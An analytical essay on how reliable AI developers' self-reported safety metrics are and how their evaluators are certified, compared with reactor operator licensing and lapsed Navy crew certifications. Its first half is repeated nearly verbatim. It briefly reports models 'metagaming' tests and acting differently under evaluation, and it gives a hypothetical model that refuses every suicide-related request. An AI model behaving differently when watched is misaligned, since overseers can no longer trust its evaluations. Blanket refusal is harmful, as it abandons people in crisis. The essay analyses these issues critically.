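# The reliability of AI developers' self-reported safety metrics and staff competence certification

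## What do AI developers report about safety, and what does it mean to certify staff?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test each model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and they publish some of the results. Outsiders do some of this testing, but much of it stays inside the companies, as Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anyone assessing a model's safety therefore relies mostly on self-reports, which are claims a company publishes about itself. A safety metric is a number or a graded judgement, such as "low risk", that the company offers as evidence. The company's own employees produce most of these metrics, and the company decides which employees are fit to do so.

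Developers make their safety claims in a few standard documents. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies had one in December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Nine of the twelve set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the framework requires more safeguards or a warning. OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds, called High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model that reaches Critical needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

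A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report test results and describe safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the evaluations the company ran before release. A risk report is a broader document that gives the developer's argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) opens with a threat model (an account of how the harm could come about), then lists numbered claims with the evidence under each. Anthropic's policy calls for a new risk report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who blogs as thezvi and reviews these documents as they come out.

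### Four kinds of claim

Safety self-reports are of four kinds: test scores, judgements about thresholds, figures about the organisation, and claims about process.

A test score comes from an evaluation, or eval, which is a set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. Anthropic had expert teams work through research scenarios with help from its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders then rated the teams' reports, and none has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the system card passage on this evaluation.

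OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Most frameworks leave words like "many" undefined, so someone has to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help to novices. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility, though METR found that xAI and the start-up Magic rely more heavily on benchmark numbers.

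Figures about the organisation cover its staff, its incidents, its spending and the pace of its work. Anthropic decided, for instance, that internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not speed up its own research enough to cross a threshold it calls Autonomy Threat Model 2. thezvi disputes this, because METR had just estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. (METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in ability.)

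Developers also make claims about process, such as that a committee held a review, staff took a course, or engineers fixed a weakness. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had "hardened" its evaluation environments after incidents of its own. Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company had also stopped running many tests that give models internet access. An outsider with access to the model can repeat a test, at least roughly, but not a past meeting, so process claims rest on records that the company keeps.

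One kind of safety claim often influences another. For example, reports about incidents affected Anthropic's judgement of its models' alignment risk, meaning the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In July 2026 Anthropic graded this risk as "very low" for Fable 5. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it wrote of "increased uncertainty" after it and others had disclosed incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. By the time of Mythos 5.2, it had raised the grade to "low".

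### One number, from design to print

Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on tests that someone built. The feasibility score of 3 out of 10 shows how many people are involved in building those tests.

The designers first chose two scenarios for Mythos 5.2, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Neither subject is a weapon, so both presumably stand in for one, and the value of the exercise depends on whether they are good stand-ins. Choosing good ones requires knowledge of both weapons and measurement, and few people have both. Anthropic itself recommends pairing measurement specialists, who decide how to sample and score answers, with subject experts, who know which risks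 are realistic.

The best report came from a team of phage experts, so the score reflects the team's skill as well as the model's. Teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to particular products and tools rather than to the model. The people who set up those tools therefore influenced the result too. A poor set-up lowers the score, which makes the model look safer.

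The graders then had to judge whether a plan on paper would work in a laboratory. They also estimated that a team without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 for those made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No one timed a team doing this, so both figures are expert opinion, and their reliability depends on the experts' judgment.

Anthropic's risk assessors interpreted the results and concluded that the model supports literature review and computational analysis very well but judges novelty badly, and that it had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. thezvi agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic never stated in advance what score would have changed it. This leaves a great deal to the assessors' judgement. Anthropic can also change the threshold. Around the release of an earlier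 model, it changed its description of the novel-weapons threat from a model that could significantly help threat actors to one that could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi points out that the new standard is harder to meet. In the policy, Anthropic called the change a revision, but in the system card it called it a clarification.

Senior people give the sign-off. Anthropic's policy gives a veto over big capability advances to the chief executive, one other top officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models used to set the thresholds. These people need to notice when a specialist's argument is weak, which is a different skill from knowing the science, so they need not know much about phages. The roles of tester and decision-maker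 can also overlap. In December 2024, Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* described Logan Graham as both the head of the Anthropic team that ran the dangerous-capability tests and the person whose job was to work out when a model was too dangerous to release.

The last group to consider is the people who write and correct the system card. Anthropic made two changes to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 after publishing it. It changed one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%, a negligible change. It also added the word "frontier" to a sentence about which future models a commitment covers, to match the wording of an earlier card. With that word added, the commitment covers fewer models than readers of the first version would have understood.

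This chain is why safety metrics and staff competence should be treated as one subject. If the graders could not tell a workable plan from one that only sounded plausible, the 3 out of 10 means little, even if Anthropic reported it honestly.

### Measurement error and construct validity

Measurement error is the difference between a test's result and the true value of what it measures. Some of this error is random. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes that minor changes to prompts or settings can shift a result. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can also shift it. Random error tends to be larger in small samples. Thirteen of the 16 phage participants (81%) told Anthropic that they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. A standard 95%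 interval for that share (Wilson's method) is about 57% to 93%, and it would be wider if teammates influenced one another's answers.

More participants would narrow the interval but would not help if the test measured the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Suppose a developer scores a model by how often it refuses to discuss suicide. A model that refuses every time gets a perfect score but leaves a person in crisis without help. Even with no error in the measurement, it would be false to conclude that the model is safe.

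Most cases are less obvious. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a model that can spot errors researchers have planted in published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose experiment has failed, although the two abilities may overlap. Batalis, a biochemist, places any fault in the claim people base on the test, not in the test itself. That seems right to me in the case of Mythos 5.2, especially for the graders' low marks. The marks support the claim that no team's report convinced the graders, which is much narrower than a claim about what the model could do for a capable attacker.

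## What do AI developers report about safety, and what does it mean to certify staff?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a model, they test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and they publish some of the results. Outsiders do part of this work, but much of it stays inside the companies, as Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anyone judging a model's safety therefore relies mostly on self-reports, which are a company's published claims about itself. A safety metric is a number or a graded judgement, such as "low risk", that the company offers as evidence. Its own employees produce most of these metrics, and the company decides which employees are fit to do so.

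AI developers make safety claims in a few standard documents. One is the safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies that had such a policy in December 2025. Nine of them set thresholds, which are capability levels at which the framework requires more safeguards or a warning. OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds, High and Critical. It requires strong safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and during development if a model reaches Critical.

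Developers publish a system card with a model to report its test results and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the company's pre-release evaluations. A risk report is broader, and in it a developer argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) opens with a threat model (an account of how the harm could come about), followed by numbered claims with the evidence under each. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents as they come out and blogs as thezvi, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy calls for a new report every three to six months.

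### Four kinds of claim

Safety self-reports are of four kinds: test scores, judgements about thresholds, figures about the organisation, and claims about process.

A test score comes from an evaluation, or eval, which is a set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. For its model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams work through research scenarios with the model's help. Graders rated the teams' reports, and none so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the passage from the system card.

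In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Most frameworks don't define words like "many", so someone has to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. Similarly, the High level for biology in OpenAI's framework depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help to novices. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility, though METR found that xAI and the start-up Magic rely more heavily on benchmark numbers.

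Figures about the organisation cover its staff, its incidents, its spending and the pace of its work. Anthropic decided, for instance, that internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not speed up its own research enough to cross a threshold it calls Autonomy Threat Model 2. thezvi disputes this, because METR had just estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. (METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in ability.)

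Developers also make claims about process, such as that a committee held a review, staff took a course, or engineers fixed a weakness. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had "hardened" its evaluation environments after incidents of its own. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reported that the company had also temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. An outsider with access to the model can repeat a test, at least roughly, but a process claim describes a past event, so it rests on records that the company keeps.

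Developers often draw on one kind of claim when making another. For example, reports of incidents seem to have influenced Anthropic's judgement of alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). In July 2026, Anthropic graded this risk as "very low" for its model Fable 5. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it wrote of "increased uncertainty" in light of recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. By the time of Mythos 5.2, the grade was "low".

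### One number, from design to print

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states, "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and adds that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on tests that someone built. Many people built the tests behind the feasibility score of 3 out of 10.

The designers first chose two scenarios for Mythos 5.2, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Neither is a weapon, so both presumably stand in for one, and the value of the exercise depends on whether they are good stand-ins. Choosing good ones takes knowledge of both weapons and measurement, and one person may not have both. Anthropic recommends pairing measurement specialists, who decide how to sample and score answers, with subject experts, who know which risks are realistic.

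The best report came from a team of phage experts, so the score reflects their skill as well as the model's. Teams also ran into significant operational problems, which Anthropic noted might lie with particular products and tools rather than with the model. The people who set up those tools influenced the result too, because a clumsy set-up lowers the score and makes the model look safer.

The graders then had to judge whether a written plan was feasible. They also estimated that a team without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5, an earlier model, was 8.4 days. Both figures are expert opinions about a hypothetical situation, so their reliability depends on the experts' judgment.

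Anthropic's risk assessors, who interpreted the results, concluded that the model supports literature review and computational analysis very well but judges novelty badly, and that it had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. thezvi agrees but asks what score would have changed the verdict. If nobody fixed that score beforehand, the verdict rests almost wholly on the assessors' judgement. Anthropic can also change the threshold's wording. Around the release of an earlier model, it changed its description of the novel-weapons threat from a model that could significantly help threat actors to one that could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new standard is harder to meet. Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the system card.

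Senior people are responsible for sign-off. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive, another top officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that appoints some of the directors) can veto big capability advances. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models behind the thresholds. These people need not know much about phages, but they do need to notice when a specialist's argument is weak. The testing and judging roles can also overlap. In December 2024, Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* described Logan Graham as both the head of the Anthropic team that ran the dangerous-capability tests and the person whose job was to work out when a model was too dangerous to release.

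The last group is the people who write and correct the system card. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a minor correction to a benchmark score, from 70.7% to 70.6%. The company also inserted the word "frontier" into a sentence about which future models a commitment covers, to match the wording of an earlier card. This made the commitment narrower than readers of the first version would have understood it to be.

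Safety metrics and staff competence should be treated as one subject because the metrics depend on the competence of the people who grade them. If the graders could not tell a workable plan from one that only sounded plausible, the 3 out of 10 result means little, even if Anthropic reported it honestly.

### Measurement error and construct validity

Measurement error is the gap between a test's result and the true value of what it measures. Some of it is due to chance. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes that minor changes to the prompt or settings can shift a result. Changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also shift it. Small samples add to the error. Thirteen of the 16 phage participants told Anthropic that they could not have finished the task within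 16 hours without the model. That is 81%, but a standard 95% interval (Wilson's method) for 13 out of 16 runs from about 57% to 93%, and the uncertainty is greater if teammates influenced one another's answers.

More participants would narrow the interval, but they would not help if the test measured the wrong thing. A test that does so lacks construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Suppose a developer scores a model's safety by how often it refuses to discuss suicide. A model that refuses every time gets a perfect score but leaves a person in crisis without help. The developer could count the refusals correctly and still be wrong to conclude that the model is safe.

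Most cases are less obvious. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) describes a model that can spot errors researchers have planted in published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose experiment has failed, although the two abilities may overlap. Batalis, a biochemist, sees the problem in the claims people base on the test, not in the test itself. Similarly, in the case of Mythos 5.2, the graders' low marks support the claim that no team's report convinced them, which is much narrower than a claim about what the model could do for a capable attacker.

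A test can also rank models correctly but give the wrong rate of misbehavior for each. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is meant to measure). These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect metagaming to make them behave better in tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

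### What it means to certify someone

Four terms are easily confused. A qualification is a record of completed education or training, such as a degree. Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a defined task to a defined standard. Certification is a formal statement, by an employer or an outside body, that a person has shown competence. Authorisation to sign off is the employer's permission to approve a result or decision on the company's behalf.

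If a developer hires a virologist to grade reports like those of the phage teams, her doctorate is a qualification, but it doesn't show that she can grade them. The developer could test this by giving her twenty old reports and comparing her marks with those of experienced graders. If the marks agree, she has shown competence, even if nobody records it. If the developer instead gives her a certificate after an afternoon of slides, she has a certification but may be bad at grading. The manager who approves the biology chapter of the system card has the authority to sign it off, but may never have graded a report.

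Her doctorate would also cover only part of the job. The Frontier Model Forum asks that outsiders who review a developer's test designs have deep expertise in both evaluation science and the risk being tested. The insiders who design the tests presumably need just as much.

Certificates also have a problem of construct validity. Batalis notes, in discussing AI tests, that passing a driving exam does not make someone a good driver, and the same applies to tests of staff. If a company tested its evaluators with multiple-choice questions about its safety framework, it would learn who remembers the framework. If it then reported that all its evaluators were certified, the figure would be accurate but would reveal little about whether they can run an evaluation.

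### The case for self-reporting, and the case against

Developers know the most about their models because they built them and can test them during training, when they can still fix the problems they find. Governments start with much less knowledge. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Some details should also stay private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that malicious actors could use some of the information, and that some, such as facts about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for much more outside scrutiny than exists today but accepts that many details are "legitimately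 confidential".

Developers benefit when their safety results look good. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing firm Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints it is easy to "do motivated reasoning" and cut safety work short to keep up with competitors. This can happen without anyone lying, because the developer chooses what to measure. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that companies often test different things, or run the same benchmark in different versions and settings. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. According to the essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, no mechanism holds companies accountable for testing well or interpreting the results well, and outside tests sometimes suggest stronger capabilities than the companies'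 own tests do.

Still, companies do publish findings that embarrass them. OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6.2 models had regressed in their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and thezvi credited it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* for reporting this plainly. A Critical rating is harder to interpret. It had a disadvantage for OpenAI, which limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, as it had announced in *Path to Astra*, but it also advertised a very strong model.

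Confidentiality is a good reason to keep a detail from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from an expert who has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues rely on this difference in their proposal for frontier AI auditing, in which third parties verify a developer's claims using non-public information. Anthropic has moved some way towards such auditing. In October 2026 it began to give a team from METR access close to an employee's, and METR is to publish the results.

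## What must staff at an AI developer prove before they do safety work?

None of the main rules on staff competence at AI developers requires a safety tester to pass an exam or a practical test. These rules are a clause of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, an appendix to an EU code of practice, and an article of the EU's AI Act. All three let the employer decide, at least at first, whether its staff are competent.

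### The competence clause of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and routines that an organisation uses to control its AI work. The same text covers any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a hospital with one diagnostic tool to a frontier developer. The standard, formally ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results".

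Clause 7.2 sets out the employer's duties. Cyberday's *ISO 42001 7.2 Competence*, a guide from a seller of compliance software, breaks them into steps. The organisation first decides what competence people need in each role that affects how its AI systems perform. It then makes sure the people in those roles have it, through education, training or work experience. If it finds a gap, it has to act, for example by running a course, and then check whether the course worked. It also has to keep records as evidence, a duty that IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, also highlights.

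The employer sets the requirements for staff who do safety work and judges who meets them. A company that wants its AI management system certified also needs an outside auditor. A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), covers the auditor's competence. But the auditor certifies the system, not individual staff.

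The clause accepts weaker evidence than the definition of competence calls for. If a developer requires only a doctorate in virology for its biology graders, a copy of the degree completes the record, even if nobody has seen the holder grade anything. An auditor could object that the requirement doesn't fit the job, but would need to know enough about grading to notice.

CEN, a European standards body, adopted the ISO/IEC text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, though compliance is still voluntary. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. A developer could name ISO/IEC 42001 or other standards in that description. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, quotes the provision.

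### Evaluators under the EU's code of practice

The EU's code concerns far fewer companies and deals more directly with the people who test models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security, which its chairs wrote for about 5 to 15 companies, according to *AI Act Documents*, a site run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act.

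The Act itself is binding. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), its safety requirements cover any company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the EU grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

Appendix 3.4 of the chapter covers qualified evaluation teams and the resources they need. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a version with few safeguards. They should also have documentation, computing power, engineering support and enough time, with at least 20 business days recommended. These conditions matter as much as the evaluators' skill. Even an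 excellent tester who gets three days with a model that refuses every dangerous request will learn little about what a determined attacker could do with it.

The Code also calls for developers to bring in independent outside evaluators for a new frontier model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the required qualification as relevant academic or professional technical expertise, and adds that evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. A doctorate or several years in a relevant job would presumably count. Neither summary mentions an exam or a practical test.

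The developer chooses its outside evaluators, so it is the first to judge whether they qualify. The European Commission can question that choice once it has enforcement powers, which Kodama and Chen say will begin in August 2026. But a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find qualified people after reasonable efforts.

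Other parts of the Code require developers to give risk teams enough resources, allow staff to challenge decisions about risk, and keep risk managers independent, with incentives to estimate risk correctly. These conditions would help a competent evaluator do the work, but an outsider could not use them to identify competent evaluators.

### The AI literacy duty after the 2026 Omnibus

From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems, whatever their size, to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff (European Commission, *AI talent, skills and literacy*). The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to make informed use of AI and to be aware of its opportunities and risks.

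The EU has since weakened this duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, only requires companies to take measures to "support the development" of literacy. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

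The lawmakers said they relaxed the duty mainly because companies had told them that a strict one did not suit every kind of provider and user, and because data suggested that it placed an extra burden on smaller firms in particular. Those are good reasons to spare a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but they are much weaker for a frontier developer, whose duty the new Article 4 also relaxes.

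Even before the Omnibus relaxed the AI literacy duty, companies had to prove little. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, said that companies needed no certificate and could keep an internal record of training instead. They had no duty to measure what their employees knew. Staff with a degree or experience in AI development would normally count as literate without further training, although this depended on the tool and on their qualifications. The Commission did warn that telling staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. Companies presumably need no more evidence under the relaxed duty.

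The employer thus judges its own staff and can use a list of courses as evidence. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules in each EU country, supervise compliance with the article. An engineer who builds evaluations would probably satisfy it when she was hired, whether or not her evaluations were good.

### What developers' own frameworks require

Developers could set a higher standard in their safety frameworks. METR identified nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks it surveyed in December 2025, including thresholds, security and accountability, but staff competence is not among them. All twelve frameworks include some form of oversight to encourage the company to carry out its own policy. Only seven address elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities in a test. Elicitation probably depends on the tester's skill more than any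 other part of the testing process does.

The frameworks name the bodies that sign off on safety decisions, but don't specify what their members had to show before they got the job. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares several of these arrangements. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient for release, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Google DeepMind, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

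The frameworks are often more exact about attackers than about staff. Microsoft's distinguishes an expert, with "PhD level education in related fields", from a medium-skilled attacker, who might have a STEM education. The version of Anthropic's policy in METR's survey gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a "basic" technical background. These details help define the threat, but it would be just as useful to know the background of the staff who assess whether a model helps such people.

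No frontier developer appears to publish a practical competence standard for the staff who run dangerous-capability tests, or for the people who approve releases. Some may have internal standards, which outsiders cannot check. METR's template includes a section on qualified evaluation teams, where a developer could publish its standard.

The law may give developers a reason not to include staff competence requirements in their published frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own framework and can be fined up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen explain. If the framework promised that only staff who had passed a practical test would grade biology evaluations, the developer would have to keep that promise even when it was short of graders before a release.

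### Personal certificates

Individuals can also earn certificates from professional bodies, such as the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) from IAPP and the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) from ISACA, an association for technology auditors. None of the rules above requires either one.

The AIGP exam requires no particular degree or work experience. It covers the basics of AI, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use. Candidates for ISACA's AAIA must already hold a recognised audit credential, such as ISACA's CISA. The AAIA exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit techniques. Both exams are multiple-choice. Holders can renew either certificate through continuing education instead of retaking the exam.

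A multiple-choice exam is a cheap way to check knowledge, and every candidate is marked by the same rules. It is very hard to pass by luck alone, but guessing does raise scores. If each question has four options, a candidate who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 70% on average, because about a quarter of the guesses will be right.

Such an exam can't show how someone would handle a real evaluation. Most candidates could probably explain what faulty tools do to a test score, but in a real evaluation nobody tells the tester that the tools are faulty. She has to see a low score, suspect the set-up, read the logs and find the fault, perhaps a few days before the planned release. Her employer can learn whether she can do this only by watching her do it or giving her a realistic exercise.

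The AIGP and the AAIA also don't test the subjects an evaluator needs most. A lawyer could earn an AIGP certificate without ever running a model, and an excellent evaluator might fail the questions on law.

### Comparison with the reactor operator licence

Nuclear reactor operators in the United States have to prove much more than staff who do safety work at AI developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each operator under Part 55 of its regulations. Under the long-standing rules for power plants, only licensed operators and supervised trainees may work a reactor's controls.

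The plant's owner trains the candidate and confirms to the NRC that the training is complete. A physician examines the candidate, because an operator who suddenly falls ill could endanger the plant. The candidate then takes a written exam, with questions drawn from a systematic analysis of operators' duties at the plant and from documents such as its operating procedures and reports of past events.

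The candidate also takes an operating test, part of it on a control room simulator. Examiners watch the candidate read instruments, respond to alarms, deal with simulated emergencies and work with the rest of the crew. Senior operators, who direct the others, answer extra written questions, including some on how to assess a situation and choose the right procedure.

During a six-year licence, operators take an operating test every year, have a medical examination every two years, and take a comprehensive written exam in each requalification cycle, which lasts no more than two years. An operator who has not worked enough shifts in a quarter must spend time on shift under supervision before returning to normal duty.

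The employer can write the licensing exam and normally runs the requalification programme. However, the NRC must approve the exam in advance, and it decides who gets a licence.

| Requirement for reactor operators | Nearest counterpart at AI developers |
|---|---|
| Analysis of the job's duties | Partial: ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations that adopt it to decide what competence each role needs |
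| Written exam on the specific plant | Weak: voluntary certificates test general knowledge of governance or audit |
| Simulator test | No published requirement |
| Medical check | No published requirement, and little need for one |
| Extra exam for those who direct others | No published requirement for people who approve releases |
| Licence from an outside body | None: the employer decides who does the work |
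| Regular requalification | No published requirement: the AIGP and AAIA rely on continuing education |

The medical check is the least useful part of the reactor scheme to copy. Commercial pressure is more likely than sudden illness to impair an evaluator's judgement, so the Code's rule on independent risk managers is a closer equivalent. The most important gap is the lack of a simulator test, which is the only part of the scheme where an examiner sees how the candidate reacts when something goes wrong.

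Engineers understand reactors well enough to build accurate simulators, and examiners generally know the right response to a given fault. In AI evaluation, however, experts may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as thezvi and Anthropic did over how Mythos 5.2 affected the pace of Anthropic's research. An examiner could fairly test whether a candidate spots a broken tool, but would find it much harder to mark the candidate's view on a disputed threshold.

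### Do AI tasks change too fast for exams?

Developers could object that their work changes too quickly for fixed exams. Anthropic, for example, changed its description of the novel-weapons threat around the release of a single model, so an exam question about the old description would have become outdated immediately. The European Commission gave a similar reason for not imposing strict AI literacy requirements. It wanted flexibility, partly because the technology evolves so fast.

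Reactor exams change over time, so this argument, though good against a fixed exam, does not apply to them. Their questions can draw on new amendments to a plant's licence and on recent incidents, and operators keep taking tests for as long as they hold a licence. If evaluators' work changes faster than reactor operators', that is a reason to test evaluators more often, because the job may no longer require the skill they showed two years ago.

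Some skills also remain useful after a particular test becomes outdated. An evaluator will still need to notice a faulty set-up, or realise that 16 participants are too few to support a confident claim. A developer could test these skills by giving candidates an old evaluation with known mistakes to find, and replace the exercise as its methods change.

Finding people to write and mark these exercises is a more serious difficulty, because the developer needs the same experts to work on its next release. For a new kind of risk, there may also be no one who knows the right answers yet. The developer could still ask several experts to mark the same reports independently and compare their marks. If the marks differ widely, the developer should be cautious about relying on any single one.

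## What happens when people are promoted faster than their competence is checked?

Employers face the most pressure to relax competence checks when trained people are scarce. They may promote people into roles before they have shown competence for them (accelerated promotion), let certificates lapse, or keep using a test whose results no longer mean much. The best-documented cases come from the US armed forces, which have formal standards for both individuals and crews.

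### The US Navy's expired certificates

In the summer of 2017, two American destroyers based in Japan, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. That September, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the Senate about lapses in Navy crews' warfare certifications, which are formal findings that a crew can do one kind of task, such as seamanship or air warfare. Among cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan, 37% of these certifications had expired by June, up from 7% in January 2015, and more than two-thirds of the expired ones had been out of date for at least five months (Pendleton, 2017, *Navy Readiness*).

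Crews of Navy ships based in Japan had little chance to renew their certifications. The Navy's planned schedules set aside 26% of the time for training on ships based in the United States, but none on ships based in Japan, whose crews trained at sea or in the short gaps between missions. The Department of Defense agreed in 2015 that this had to change, and reported that it had drawn up new schedules. When GAO asked again in August 2017, Pacific Fleet officials said the schedules for these ships were still under review.

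When a Navy crew's certificate lapsed, the ship's captain wrote a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan (RAMP) explaining why the crew could not renew it, what the risks were, how to reduce them in the meantime, and when the crew would recertify. Headquarters then decided whether to send the ship out anyway. In its own review of the accidents, the U.S. Navy (2017) wrote that such lapses should have been rare, but nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one. Almost all the plans gave the same cause, too little time for training, and the same remedy, training later, which did nothing to reduce the risk in the meantime. The Navy concluded that the plans had become an "administrative acknowledgement" that a certificate had expired.

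Bryan Clark, a retired submariner, told Military Times (2017) that a measure suited to a temporary rise in demand had become the way the Navy operated. Several retired senior officials had never heard of the programme. Demand kept rising, and the average time the fleet's cruisers and destroyers spent at sea went from 116 days in 2015 to 162 in 2016. The ships kept completing their missions, and commanders took this as a sign that their earlier decisions had been sound, although a crew operating under a waiver may avoid an accident only through luck.

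GAO's 37% figure was the share of certificates that had expired. Military Times and The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) both misreported it as a share of ships. Close to 100% of the ships had at least one expired certificate.

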